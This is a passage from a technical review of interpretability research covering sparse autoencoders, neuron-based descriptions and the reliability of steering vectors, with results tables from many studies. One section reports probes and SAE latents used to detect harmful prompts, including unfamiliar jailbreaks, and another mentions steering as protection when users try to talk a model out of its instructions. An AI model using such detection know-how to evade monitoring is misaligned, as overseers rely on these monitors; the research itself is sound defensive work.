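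Random variation also makes SAEs hard to compare. When Chanin tested the same SAE five times, the results implied that one run of each can reliably separate two SAEs only if their single-latent probing scores differ by at least 0.035. A newer version of the test uses 113 datasets instead of five and needs a difference of only 0.004. In Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues' table, the probing scores of the trained SAE and the frozen decoder differ by 0.03, which was not significant over three runs, but a more precise test might well separate them. The interpretability and editing tests need real text, so nobody can check them against SynthSAEBench's known features.

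Learned latents can outperform random directions on a more specific task. *SAE-Audit* (2026) looked for the single latent that best detected each of many attributes of clinical trials. These latents averaged an F1 of 0.40, compared with 0.22 for random directions and 0.14 for neurons. But a probe predicting whether a trial would be completed was only 1.8 points more accurate with the SAE than with a random dictionary, which is within the margin of error. An SAE may make a concept easier to find in a single latent without giving a probe more information overall.

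### Networks that have learned nothing

Heap and colleagues randomised the language model instead of the SAE. They took Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, replaced their weights with random numbers of similar size, and trained SAEs on the resulting activations. A separate language model then described 100 latents from each SAE and used the descriptions to judge which tokens activated them.

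In many settings, the descriptions for random models scored about as well as those for trained ones. The gap was clear in the smallest models and narrowed in the larger ones. As a control, the researchers replaced every token's embedding with fresh random noise, and the scores fell nearly to chance.

The description scores may be similar because a random network still turns the same word into similar activations each time, so an SAE can find a latent for that word. Heap and colleagues measured how many different tokens activated each latent. In trained models, latents became less tied to particular tokens in later layers, as we would expect if those layers represent more abstract concepts, while in random models they stayed tied to one or a few tokens. The SAEs had therefore learned different things from the two kinds of model, but the description scores did not show this difference.

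According to a comment in the forum thread *Can somebody ELI5 how much I should update on the recent SAE*, Adam Karvonen, Sam Marks and others accepted the results but thought the automated descriptions used in scoring partly explained them. *Evaluating SAE Interpretability Without Explanations* (Paulo and Belrose, 2026) raises the related problem that a score based on descriptions mixes up how interpretable a latent is with how well a language model can write and use its description.

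Heap and colleagues suggest that SAE interpretations of random networks may be faithful, since such networks preserve the structure of their input. On this view, the experiment shows that a high description score cannot establish that a latent reflects something the model learned, so researchers need a random model for comparison. It does not show that latents are illusory.

### Agreement between training runs

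If latents correspond to real units of a model, two SAEs trained on the same activations should find the same ones. In 2025, Paulo and Belrose found that training runs identical except for the random seed shared only about 30% of their latents, as Chanin reports.

Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues studied this in more detail in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (2026), using 96 TopK SAEs for GPT-2 that differed only in their random starting weights. They counted a latent as reappearing in another run if that run had a decoder direction with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 to the latent's own. On average, a latent reappeared in 75% of the other runs. About half of the latents were stable, reappearing in at least 95% of the other runs, and a tenth were unstable, reappearing in at most 5%. These figures are not directly comparable with the 30% because agreement depends on the SAE's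 settings and on how strictly researchers define a match.

The type of SAE makes a large difference:

| SAE type and L0 | Explained variance | Stable latents | Unstable latents |
|---|---|---|---|
| L1, 62 | 0.83 | 81% | 0.3% |
| JumpReLU, 58 | 0.88 | 62% | 3% |
| TopK, 64 | 0.89 | 52% | 10% |

TopK came closest to the true features on synthetic data but was the least repeatable of these three. Repeatable results can still be wrong, because separate runs can make the same mistake. For example, absorption makes the representation sparser in every run, so it could produce the same misleading latents each time. More training data reduced instability but did not eliminate it.

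Unstable latents matter less to the model. Gerasimov and colleagues deleted four times as many unstable latents as stable ones, because the unstable ones are rarely active, but deleting the stable latents still did far more damage to both the reconstruction and GPT-2's predictions. Descriptions of unstable latents often concerned word fragments, capital letters or punctuation, while descriptions of stable latents more often involved phrases and broader meanings.

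Taken together, however, the unstable latents covered much the same part of the activation space in each run, even though their individual directions differed, so they were not just noise. A synthetic experiment shows how this can happen. Of 100 features in 32 dimensions, the researchers placed 20 in a single plane and let the other 80 point in general directions. SAEs recovered the 80 almost perfectly in every run, but latents for the 20 reappeared only about a quarter of the time. Many sets of directions can describe the same plane, and the starting weights influence which set an SAE learns. This supports one possible cause, but it doesn't show that every unstable latent in GPT-2 arises this way.

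Stability also distinguishes trained models from random ones, which the description scores failed to do. When Gerasimov and colleagues trained SAEs on a GPT-2 with random weights, the share of stable latents fell sharply, although many latents still had descriptions that scored well.

Two latents can point in the same direction and still be active on different inputs, so Li (2026), in *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds*, compared the effects of removing them. The experiment used two image models, DINOv2 and SigLIP, with five SAEs for each of three settings. Li removed a latent's contribution and recorded the change in the model's output, then did the same with the closest latent from another run. Li counted the two latents as equivalent if the difference between the changes was at most half the size of the first change.

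Between 12% and 70% of pairs passed, depending on the setting. None passed when the second SAE had random decoder directions, so this test clearly separates learned directions from random ones. Comparing the decoder and encoder directions of both latents predicted the outcome correctly for at least 96% of pairs, so researchers could make this comparison first, before running the more demanding test.

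An SAE's width also affects which latents appear. Leask and colleagues argued in 2025 that latents are not canonical units, meaning that they are not the single correct set of parts of a model. According to Gerasimov and colleagues, Leask's team showed that latents change with dictionary size and that researchers can merge latents from different dictionaries. An SAE can still be useful for a particular purpose, but a missing latent is weak evidence that the model lacks a feature, since another dictionary might contain a latent for it.

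Even on the same model, a second training run therefore reproduces only part of the first run's dictionary. One remedy is to combine several runs. Gerasimov and colleagues pooled latents from separate SAEs, removed near-duplicates and built a new SAE from the ones that reappeared most often across runs. After brief further training, the new SAE explained nearly as much variance as an ordinary one and had similar benchmark scores, but the method requires training several SAEs first.

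## Comparisons of sparse autoencoders with simpler methods

An SAE that misses features and changes between training runs could still be useful if it did a practical job better than simpler tools. When researchers already know which concept they want to detect or steer towards, they can use tools such as prompts, probes, fine-tuning and differences of means, and at least one of these has beaten SAEs in most direct comparisons since 2025. SAEs look better when nobody has specified the concept in advance, but in late 2026 researchers returned to using the model's own neurons for that job too, which requires no extra training.

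### Steering and detection in AxBench

Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025), in *AxBench*, compared methods on two tasks: getting a model to write about a given concept, and detecting that concept in text. They took the concepts from the published labels of Gemma Scope latents, 500 for each of two layers in Gemma 2 2B and two layers in Gemma 2 9B, so every concept already had a latent that supposedly represented it. Methods that learn from labelled examples used 144 replies per concept: 72 that GPT-4o-mini wrote to include the concept, and 72 ordinary replies from the Gemma model.

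The steering test used ten everyday instructions per concept. The researchers chose the steering strength on five of them and scored the replies to the other five with the 0-to-2 rule described earlier. The detection test included near misses, in which an ambiguous word appears in a different sense. Its score, AUROC, is the probability that a text with the concept ranks above one without it, so 0.5 is chance. These are averages over the four layers:

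| Method | Steering | Detection |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.89 | 0.93 |
| LoRA, a cheap form of fine-tuning | 0.62 | not tested |
| ReFT-r1 | 0.54 | 0.94 |
| Difference of means | 0.24 | 0.94 |
| Probe | 0.10 | 0.94 |
| SAE latent chosen by its label | 0.17 | 0.70 |
| SAE latent chosen with labelled examples | 0.16 | 0.92 |

ReFT-r1, Wu and colleagues' own method, trains a single direction both to detect a concept and to produce it when added to the activations.

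Using labelled examples to choose the latent that best detects a concept, instead of relying on published labels, raised detection from 0.70 to 0.92 but left steering as weak as before. Bad labels therefore explain much of the SAEs' poor detection, but apparently not their poor steering. Similarly, probe directions were among the best for detection but among the worst for steering.

In *Steering LLMs?*, Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) argue that Wu and colleagues underestimated SAEs because they steered with badly labelled latents. To find better latents, Jørgensen and Hansen used posts from 11 Stack Exchange forums, where users tag their questions with words such as "baseball". For each latent, they measured the share of a post's tokens on which it was active, and predicted the tag whenever that share passed a threshold.

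The researchers scored the predictions with a version of F1 that treats every tag as equally rare. Suppose 100 of 10,000 posts have a tag, and a latent picks out 90 of them plus 10 others. Its ordinary F1 is 0.90. Adjusting the score to a tag that occurs once in a thousand posts makes each false positive count about ten times as much, and F1 falls to 0.62. The adjustment favours latents that are seldom active outside their topic. The researchers then dropped latents that seemed to have little effect on the model's output, kept the 50 best pairs of latent and tag, and tried 20 steering strengths for each pair.

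With latents chosen this way, SAEs steered Gemma 2 9B nearly as well as LoRA, but not as well as prompting. Jørgensen and Hansen consider the comparison with prompting somewhat unfair, since developers train these models to follow instructions. This objection hardly matters to a user who only wants the output, but it matters more to someone who steers because prompts can fail, for example when another user tries to talk the model out of its instructions. The AxBench scores don't cover that case.

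The two studies also differ in that Wu and colleagues needed a latent for each of 500 sampled concepts, while Jørgensen and Hansen kept only the best matches. Jørgensen and Hansen's result shows that an SAE contains some latents that steer well and that these can be found using labelled data. A user who wants to steer towards a particular concept may still find no such latent, and anyone with enough labelled posts to search for one could also train a direction on them.

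SAEs have done better on some narrow tasks. Wu and colleagues cite a 2024 experiment in which Karvonen and others used SAEs to stop a model from writing regular expressions (compact patterns for searching text) in its code. No competing method was better at both preventing regular expressions and preserving the model's other abilities.

### Which latents steer well

If the difficulty lies in choosing latents, researchers might start with SAEs whose latents are easiest to interpret. Wang, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested this idea in *Does Higher Interpretability Imply Better Utility?* They trained 90 SAEs on three models (Gemma 2 2B, Qwen2.5 3B and Gemma 2 9B), using five SAE types and six sparsity levels (L0 between about 50 and 820). They gave each SAE a description-based interpretability score and an AxBench steering score based on 100 latents.

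Across all pairs of SAEs, the rank correlation between interpretability and steering scores was 0.30, meaning that the SAE with the higher interpretability score was also better for steering in about 65% of pairs, against 50% by chance. The correlation was strongest among the sparsest SAEs, at 0.54. It weakened as more latents became active, and at an L0 of about 520 it was slightly but not significantly negative. Jørgensen and Hansen, however, found usable latents in both sparse and less sparse SAEs, so a low L0 may not be essential if the labels are good.

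Wang and colleagues then selected latents by their effect on next-token prediction. They amplified one latent and measured the change in the negative log-probability of the most likely token. For instance, if that token's probability rises from 50% to 90%, the measure falls from 0.69 to 0.11, a change of −0.59. They looked for latents that changed this measure greatly in either direction and compared them with latents chosen by the output score, an existing measure of whether amplifying a latent promotes its associated tokens.

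| Latents used for steering | Gemma 2 2B | Qwen2.5 3B | Gemma 2 9B |
|---|---|---|---|
| No selection | 0.13 | 0.17 | 0.14 |
| Selected by output score | 0.23 | 0.29 | 0.26 |
| Selected by change in confidence | 0.33 | 0.40 | 0.29 |

The paper reports a 52.52% gain over the output score, but that figure is the difference between two percentage gains over unselected latents. Measured directly against the output-score results, the average gain is about 30%. Some of that gain may be luck, because the researchers tested several groups of high-ranking latents for each SAE and kept the group that steered best.

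Among the selected latents, the correlation between interpretability and steering fell to 0.08, which is indistinguishable from zero. Description scores don't measure a latent's effect on the output, so there was little reason to expect them to match steering performance. Consistent with this, a preliminary Anthropic note from May 2026 reports that a unit's connections to later parts of the model predict whether steering with it will work.

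### Detecting a known property

AxBench gave its probes clean, evenly balanced examples. Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, tested harder conditions in which SAEs ought to have an advantage. If a latent already matches a concept, a probe that uses it should need fewer examples and be less easily misled by bad ones. They used 113 datasets and four conditions: few examples, very uneven classes, wrong labels, and test data that differed from the training data. The SAE probes used a small set of latents, and the baselines were standard classifiers trained on the original activations.

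SAE probes did best on some datasets, but this is weak evidence for them, since six equally good methods would each do best on about a sixth of the datasets. The researchers therefore tested whether adding SAE probes to a set of ordinary methods, then using whichever method did best on validation data, improved results. It did not do so consistently. SAEs helped reveal mislabelled examples and misleading cues in the datasets, but simple baselines could do this about as well.

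Google DeepMind's interpretability team reached a similar conclusion when it tried to detect harmful intent in users' prompts, including jailbreaks of a kind absent from the training data (Smith, Rajamanoharan et al., 2025, *Negative Results for Sparse Autoencoders on Downstream Tasks*). A linear probe on the residual stream was almost perfect, even on the unfamiliar prompts. A single SAE latent could not fit even the training data. A probe on about 20 latents did well on familiar prompts but clearly worse on unfamiliar ones.

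They found two reasons for the gap. Training the SAEs on chat data closed about half of it, so the original dictionaries probably lacked some of the relevant concepts. A linear probe trained on SAE reconstructions also generalised worse than one trained on the original activations. The reconstructions must therefore have lost information about harmful intent.

The comparison was slightly biased against SAEs. Before the final test, the team used sparse probes to find misleading cues in its data and removed those cues, which may have kept the ordinary probe from relying on them. The team thought it could have found the cues without SAEs, given more time. Partly because of these results, the team changed its research priorities.

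Better SAEs might narrow these gaps, but researchers need a way to identify them. Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025) built *SAEBench*, which scores SAEs on eight measures, and applied it to more than 200 SAEs of eight types. Better reconstruction at a given sparsity did not reliably lead to better results on practical tasks. For example, Matryoshka SAEs were slightly worse on the usual measures but much better at keeping concepts separate, and their advantage grew with dictionary width.

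SAEBench mainly compares SAEs with one another, so a high rank doesn't mean that an SAE beats a plain probe. Some of its scores are also weak evidence for the ranking itself. Partly random SAEs came close to trained ones, and on synthetic data two of the tests did not give the correct dictionary a better score.

### Concepts that nobody has named

An SAE needs neither the labelled examples that a probe requires nor the written description of a concept that a prompt requires. Peng, Movva and colleagues (2025) base their argument on this difference in *Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknown Concepts, Not to Act on Known Concepts*. They observe that the negative results come from tasks in which researchers had already chosen the concept, such as probing and steering. In the more successful uses, researchers start with a question like "What distinguishes these two sets of texts?" and look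 for possible answers among the features in the SAE's dictionary.

One of their main examples is a method for generating hypotheses, which Movva, Peng and colleagues developed the same year. To find out what makes readers click on a headline, for instance, the researchers train an SAE on numerical summaries of headlines, select the latents that best predict clicks, and have a language model describe them. Each description becomes a hypothesis, which they test on headlines not used in the search. On real datasets, this method produced about twice as many statistically significant findings as methods that have a language model propose hypotheses directly, and it used between a tenth and a hundredth of the computing power.

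A later comparison by Jiang, Sun and colleagues (2025), *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders*, supports the argument. They used latents to describe large collections of documents and look for differences between them. This method found larger differences than a language model that read the documents, at between an eighth and a half of the cost. For instance, it showed that Grok 4 clarified ambiguous requests more often than nine other leading models.

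An unstable dictionary does less harm in this kind of work. The latents only supply candidates, and a candidate that reflects nothing real should fail when researchers check it on new texts. A missing latent is a bigger problem, because researchers then miss the pattern.

These successes concern patterns in text, though, and a latent can describe a text well without matching anything the language model uses in its own computation. How well SAEs do also depends on the methods they are compared with. Movva's and Jiang's teams compared them with language models that read text, while Kantamneni and colleagues found that ordinary classifiers could also expose unexpected cues in a dataset. Researchers who want to discover how a model works can instead examine its neurons directly.

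### The model's own neurons

A feed-forward block already writes its output as a sum of directions. Each neuron produces one number, a, and the block adds up the neurons' fixed output vectors, w, in those amounts:

FeedForward(h) = a₁w₁ + a₂w₂ + a₃w₃ + …

An SAE's decoder has the same form, but its directions are learned and its sum is only approximate. The neurons' sum is exact.

Some of the evidence favouring SAE latents over neurons came from an unhelpful comparison. Earlier work on circuits (sets of units that together produce a behaviour) compared SAE latents with the entries of the block's output vector, which mix the contributions of all the neurons. Arora and colleagues used the neuron activations a₁, a₂ and so on instead of those entries, and the circuits became about 100 times smaller.

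They tested this on the verb-agreement task in Llama 3.1 8B mentioned earlier. Given "The athlete that the managers like", for example, the model should assign a higher probability to "does" than to "do". The researchers ranked neurons by their estimated effect on this gap, kept the highest-ranking ones, and set the rest to their average values. A good circuit preserves the gap on its own, and ablating it removes the gap. Once the researchers estimated each neuron's effect more accurately, a circuit of about 200 neurons met both conditions almost perfectly, and circuits made of SAE latents were no smaller.

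The agreement result is narrow because the task is simple grammar tested on template sentences. The paper also studied questions in which the model has to work out which state a city is in before naming the state's capital. Small groups of neurons represented the intermediate steps, and steering them changed the model's answer.

Tigges, Kowal and colleagues at Goodfire, an interpretability company, made a much broader case in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (November 2026). They studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model. On every token, they kept the strongest 320 of the 4,096 neurons in each layer's selected experts and set the other 92.2% to zero. The model's prediction loss rose by 2.9%. If the loss started at 2, for example, it would rise by 0.058, making the correct token about 6% less probable on average. Most of the weak activity therefore contributes little to the model's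 predictions, which leaves far fewer neurons to explain on each token.

The researchers next traced which earlier neurons drive a neuron and which later ones use its output. They grouped its strong activations by these connections. Most neurons had only one group, or one that mattered far more than the rest. Two texts with little in common can fall into the same group if the neuron plays the same role in both.

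AI agents then wrote a description of each neuron, which the researchers tested in three ways:

- **Detection.** A language model used the description to tell passages that activated the neuron from random text, with 95% accuracy.
- **Simulation.** A language model predicted the neuron's strong activations token by token. Putting these predictions in place of the ablated neuron repaired 73% of the damage that could be repaired.
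- **Writing.** Agents wrote passages that activated neurons more strongly than anything in a corpus of ten billion tokens.

The 95% is less impressive than it sounds because random text is rarely related to a given neuron. As with SAE latents, a description that is too broad can still score well, and near misses would be a harder test. The simulation result is stronger evidence because it depends on the timing and strength of the activity and on its effect on the model. The writing test also requires a fairly accurate description, although agents can pack a neuron's triggers into a passage more densely than natural text does.

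### Neurons as detectors and steering vectors

Two posts from Anthropic's Fellows programme, both published on 23 November 2026, examine what neurons contribute to a model's output and whether they are useful in practice. In the first, *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) argue that researchers had paid too much attention to the inputs that activate a neuron. For example, one neuron in Llama 3.1 8B is active for a password-cracking program and for the author of a Gospel. These inputs seem unrelated, but the neuron writes the token "John" for both (the program is called John the Ripper).

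The researchers found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. A neuron could still contribute different concepts in different contexts, so this result does not show that neurons have only one meaning. A person who saw such a neuron active would need to know the context to tell which concept it was contributing.

They also moved neurons' outputs to other layers and found that an output vector keeps roughly the same meaning across most of the model. Facts were spread across neurons, and making the model get one wrong usually required changing many of them. But the neurons involved generally represented concepts related to the fact, so a researcher could still follow how the model recalled it.

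A neuron is a kind of steering vector built into the model, adding its output vector only in certain contexts. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap used neurons as ready-made tools. A Claude agent or a simple similarity search chose the neurons based on their descriptions, the passages that activated them most, and the tokens their output vectors promote.

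These neurons generally detected harmful text better than keyword or similarity search. They usually did less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples, much as SAE latents do less well than probes. As steering vectors, they worked about as well as trained methods, whereas SAE latents chosen by label did worse than trained methods in AxBench. The experiments used different models and concepts, so it is unclear from the scores whether a neuron is a better steering vector than a latent. Still, the results are a reason for researchers who propose an SAE for steering to compare it with neurons as well as with prompts.

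Neurons are also easier to use in a new model than sparse autoencoder features, because every model with feed-forward blocks already has neurons and researchers don't have to train a dictionary to find them. Researchers still have to write and check new descriptions for each model, since neuron 2,760 in one model has no relation to neuron 2,760 in another.

### Did researchers read too much into superposition?

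Goodfire's researchers draw a larger conclusion from the neuron results. In October 2026, Cammarata argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that the early evidence for superposition, some of which Cammarata had helped to find, had been misread. In 2019, Cammarata and Chris Olah described a circuit in the image classifier InceptionV1 in which a car feature seemed to spread into several unrelated dog neurons. They concluded that the network was storing the car feature in a combination of neurons from which a later layer could recover it. Cammarata has since re-examined the circuit and found no later neuron that uses this combination.

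InceptionV1's last layer had also seemed almost impossible to interpret. Cammarata retrained the network at the same size and on the same data, but with later improvements to its architecture, and judged 99–100% of that layer's neurons easy to interpret. Versions across a 300-fold range of sizes were also broadly interpretable. Smaller versions had coarser neurons, such as one for many kinds of car where a larger network had several specific ones, rather than neurons that combined unrelated things. The superposition hypothesis would instead lead us to expect smaller networks to overlap their features more, because they have less space.

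For language models, the essay relies on preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B. Neurons in such models can have positive or negative outputs, and Cammarata treats each sign, or pole, separately. About 90% of poles seemed to have one main function, often with minor related ones, and another 7% had two related functions. Between 2% and 4% remained unexplained. In 2023, a project that Cammarata had started at OpenAI counted only about 1.7% of neurons as interpretable by its most generous measure.

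Cammarata attributes most of the remaining mixtures to recursive generalisation, in which a neuron extends from one meaning to related ones. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and finally "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Someone who saw only the final neuron might think its inputs had nothing in common.

The essay presents its claim as a working hypothesis and acknowledges that the 90% figure depends on how weak an activation still counts and on what counts as one job. The word "related" is also vague. If "do it yourself" counts as an offshoot of "iy", it is hard to say which mixtures of meanings would refute the claim. Tracking a neuron through training is a better test, because it can show whether the meanings developed from one another.

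The sparsity result has drawn a more specific objection. Tigges and colleagues reported it for a single model, so inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, repeated the measurement on 23 open models with between 270 million and 35 billion parameters. They fixed the allowed rise in loss at 2.9% and counted how many neurons each model had to keep per token. In every dense family (ordinary models without experts), larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons but a larger number:

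| Family | Sizes compared | Neurons needed per token |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270M and 27B | 14,000 and 286,000 |
| Qwen3 | 0.6B and 14B | 31,000 and 187,000 |
| OLMo | 1B and 7B | 45,000 and 105,000 |
| Granite | 2B and 8B | 121,000 and 170,000 |

In Gemma 3, the share fell from 37.9% to 21.5%, but the total number of neurons grew 36-fold. Nobody could read the resulting 286,000 activations for one token, which is a serious obstacle to a complete account of what the model is doing. It matters less to a researcher studying a single behaviour, because most of those neurons will be irrelevant to it. For example, only 200 neurons controlled verb agreement.

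The same study found that Goodfire's 7.8% omits the shared expert in Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, which processes every token and which Tigges and colleagues left untouched. If we count its neurons, their procedure keeps about 18% of the active neurons. A more efficient procedure, which ranks all the neurons together, still has to keep 12% to stay within the same loss.

Some of the neurons' apparent selectivity may come from the router. If a router sends mostly legal text to one expert, a neuron there can look specific to law because it rarely receives anything else. In two other mixture-of-experts models, inneratom-ai sorted the same tokens with a standard clustering method instead of the router, and the neurons looked almost as selective. inneratom-ai has not run this check on Goodfire's model, where the choice of expert depends much less on the identity of the token.

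In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, testingthewaters (2026) questions the texts used in these tests, because safety researchers care most about behaviour in unfamiliar situations and the descriptions might not work there. The post suggests testing the descriptions on patterns that a model has to learn from the prompt itself, gibberish, tokens known to cause strange behaviour, system prompts and jailbreaks. A description that fits ordinary web text could fail on all of these. The same objection applies to SAE labels, which also come from the texts that researchers happened to run through the model.

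Researchers at Anthropic still held the older view in August 2026. Turner, Wu and Batson (2026), in *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, describe neurons as polysemantic and treat superposition as a reason a model's weights are hard to read. They add that the weights would be hard to read even with perfectly clean units, because all the units communicate through a residual stream with far fewer dimensions than there are units, so their directions must overlap. The weights might then show a strong connection between a unit for tax law and a unit for birdsong, even though the two are never active together and the connection does nothing useful. In Claude 3.5 Haiku, many of the connections between learned units went unused over millions of tokens.

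Linsefors (2026), in *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, takes a position between the two camps, expecting features to overlap in the residual stream but not in the neurons. Linsefors argues that compression is more necessary in the stream because every layer shares it. Overlap in both places would create too much interference, and the work of correcting the errors would probably outweigh the savings. Linsefors also notes that a recent method for splitting a model's weights into working parts found fewer parts than neurons in the feed-forward blocks, whereas we would expect more if there were superposition there.

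If Linsefors is right, the case against SAEs depends on where researchers use them. In a feed-forward block, a trained dictionary would be an approximate copy of one the model already has. The residual stream has no neurons and no privileged axes, so researchers still have to find the directions, using a probe if they know what they are looking for and an SAE or something similar if they don't. Most of the SAEs in the steering and probing comparisons above are applied to the residual stream, where neurons cannot simply replace them.

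## Experiments on how reliably steering works within one model

The comparisons above rank methods by their average effect over many prompts. Users of a steering vector also need to know how often it fails on individual prompts and what else it changes. *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors* (Tan, Chanin and colleagues, 2024) was the first paper to measure the effect prompt by prompt, and most later work on reliability builds on its test.

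### Steering in the wrong direction

Tan and colleagues built difference-of-means vectors for 40 behaviours from two-option questions and tested them on Llama 2 7B Chat and Qwen 1.5 14B Chat. For each question, they took the model's raw score for the answer that shows the behaviour and subtracted its score for the other answer. They measured this gap at seven steering strengths from −1.5 to 1.5, fitted a straight line, and called its slope steerability. A negative slope means the vector pushes the model away from the behaviour it should promote.

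Slopes varied widely between questions for every behaviour, and for several behaviours almost half of the questions had negative slopes. An average can hide this. If a vector raises the gap by 3 on half the questions and lowers it by 1 on the other half, the average gain is 1 and the vector looks successful.

Part of the problem came from the answer format. Although the researchers made A and B the matching answer equally often, the corrigibility vector worked better when the matching answer was B, and other vectors worked better with A. "Yes" and "No" had similar effects. These cues explained much of the variation in some datasets but left most of it unexplained in others. A vector that only favoured the letter A would help on half the questions and hurt on the other half, so we would expect a failure rate near 50% from a vector with no information about the behaviour.

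The researchers also added instructions to the prompts that encouraged or discouraged the behaviour. Vectors that worked on the original prompts mostly kept working, though usually less well. The rank correlation between steerability on the old and new prompts was 0.89 in Llama and 0.69 in Qwen. Vectors tended to transfer better when the unsteered model behaved similarly under both prompts, although this relationship was weak. The relationship is awkward for safety work because people often want to steer a model towards something it does not normally do.

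### Measurements that predict success

Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, searched the activations used to compute a steering vector for signs that it would be unreliable. They tested 36 behaviours in Llama 2 7B Chat. Steering had the opposite of the intended effect on about a third of all questions, and this share ranged from 3% to 50% across individual behaviours.

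Two measurements predicted these differences. Directional agreement is the average cosine similarity between the steering vector and the activation difference for each pair of answers. Separation is the distance between the two sets of activations along the steering direction, relative to their spread. Steering had larger effects and failed less often on behaviours with high directional agreement or clear separation.

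Low agreement also shortens the steering vector, because differences that point in different directions partly cancel when averaged. In a longer thesis on the same experiments, Braun divided the average length of the individual differences by the length of the steering vector. The ratio was about 2 for the most steerable behaviours and above 4 for the least. If all the differences were equally long, their average cosine similarity with the vector would be one divided by this ratio. That gives about 0.5 for the most steerable behaviours, which is still only a rough match, and under 0.25 for the least.

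Rewording the prompts did not make steering reliable. Braun and colleagues built vectors from seven kinds of prompt, some with an explicit instruction and some with five worked examples. For the same behaviour, the resulting vectors had cosine similarities as low as 0.07, yet they steered about equally well, and each kind failed on between 29% and 43% of questions. Instructions made the activation differences agree more closely. With an instruction and no answer attached, ten pairs of prompts were enough for a stable vector, while the plain format needed about 150. But steering was no more reliable, perhaps because the shared instruction adds the same thing to every difference. Agreement can still help researchers pick a behaviour that can be steered, but increasing it by adding instructions doesn't make a behaviour steerable.

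The thesis also reports that trained classifiers could separate the two sets of activations almost perfectly, even for behaviours that were hard to steer. This is only weak evidence that the model represents those behaviours clearly, because Braun measured separation on the same activations used to train each classifier. Each classifier had 1,000 activations with 4,096 entries each, and when there are fewer points than dimensions, a flat boundary can almost always separate them perfectly, whatever their labels.

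Bhattarai and Alhanai (2026), in *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models*, extended the search to 38 datasets and six models with 3 to 14 billion parameters. Their best predictor was a signal-to-noise ratio:

SNR = ‖v‖² / (variance of positive set + variance of negative set)

Here v is the difference of means, and each variance is the average squared distance of the activations from their own mean. In the earlier example with cheerful and gloomy answers, ‖v‖² is 10 and each variance is 1, so the ratio is 5.

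Across datasets and layers, this ratio had a correlation of 0.76 with steerability, so it accounts for about 58% of the variation. Directional agreement predicted steerability almost as well. The correlation remained strong after the researchers controlled for the layer or the dataset. Some of the correlation may be automatic, though, because a longer vector raises the ratio and also pushes harder at the same multiplier, even if its direction is no better. Braun and colleagues' failure rate largely avoids this problem, because lengthening a vector doesn't reverse the direction of a small push. Directional agreement predicted the failure rate too.

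Bhattarai and Alhanai generated artificial activations with a known feature direction to find out why the ratio works. The ratio had a rank correlation of 0.91 with how well the difference of means recovered that direction, but no measurable relation to how much the features overlapped. Steering may therefore fail because the examples give a poor estimate of the right direction. But the artificial data was built with one right direction, which a real behaviour may not have.

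### Changing the task and combining vectors

In most of these tests, researchers built and tested each vector on similar questions. Subbiah and colleagues took the vectors for 36 writing preferences described earlier, built from answers to general questions, and used them to steer 125 summaries and 100 emails. Many preferences were much weaker there than in the answers to general questions. Headings and second-person narration transferred poorly in both Qwen2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B, while tweet style became stronger. More preferences faded in summaries than in emails, which the researchers thought was because summaries are more impersonal. The exact losses are uncertain because a different language model judged the summaries and emails, using a different scale.

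*How Far Can You Steer?* (Raj, 2026) found a similar loss for sycophancy. Raj built vectors from political questions and tested them on questions about language-processing research, and vice versa. Where steering had clearly worked in the original domain, the median effect in the new one was 46.5% as large. Results also depend on the goal of steering. *What Can We Actually Steer?* (2025) reports that Brumley and colleagues found function vectors did better on tasks that need precision, while another kind of vector built from example prompts did better at shifting behaviour.

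Subbiah and colleagues also compared ways of combining vectors, since a writer may want several preferences at once. The table shows the results for two vectors on the original kind of question. The drop is relative to steering for one preference alone, and all scores are out of 100. The researchers treated text with a coherence score below 75 as partly incoherent.

| Method | Qwen: drop in preference score | Qwen: coherence | Llama: drop in preference score | Llama: coherence |
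|---|---|---|---|---|
| Remove the overlap, then add | 29 | 37 | 16 | 56 |
| Add at different layers | 27 | 41 | 19 | 48 |
| Average the tuned vectors | 30 | 48 | 20 | 65 |
| Average at equal length, layer 16 | 40 | 97 | 26 | 95 |
| Average at equal length, layer 20 | 20 | 76 | 23 | 88 |

With four vectors on the summaries and emails, most methods scored zero or lower for the preferences, on a scale from −2 to 2.

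Some of this loss comes from dilution. When researchers average four vectors of equal length and keep the coefficient fixed, each vector is applied at a quarter of the strength it would have alone. This lower strength also explains why the text stays coherent. Subbiah and colleagues suggest raising the coefficient as the number of vectors grows, which means tuning it again for each combination. Keeping every vector at full strength avoids the dilution but makes the text much less coherent.

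Steering one behaviour can also change another. Raj measured this for every pair of seven behaviours in four models. When two vectors pointed in similar directions, steering with one tended to increase the other's behaviour too, but the rank correlation was only 0.29, and the degree of similarity was almost useless for predicting the size of the side effect. Comparing two vectors' directions is therefore a poor substitute for testing them together.

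### Hewitt's counterexamples

Hewitt used gradient descent to train two vectors that each steer towards their own task but whose sum steers towards a third, unrelated task. His other experiment produced the four-task vector described earlier. He concludes that researchers should not rely on the linear representation hypothesis and should expect a network to respond to any intervention in a complicated way.

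Such vectors are possible because the later layers of a network are nonlinear, so the network can respond differently to the activations h + v₁, h + v₂ and h + v₁ + v₂. The effects of v₁ and v₂ have to add up only when both vectors are small. A steering vector also has thousands of adjustable entries, and Hewitt's training had to meet only a few conditions.

Critics could object that these vectors are unnatural, since Hewitt searched for a direction with odd effects and ordinary text may never produce activations like the ones he created. He answers that averages of activations in high-dimensional spaces are also odd, and invites anyone who disagrees to give a defensible definition of "natural" that excludes his examples.

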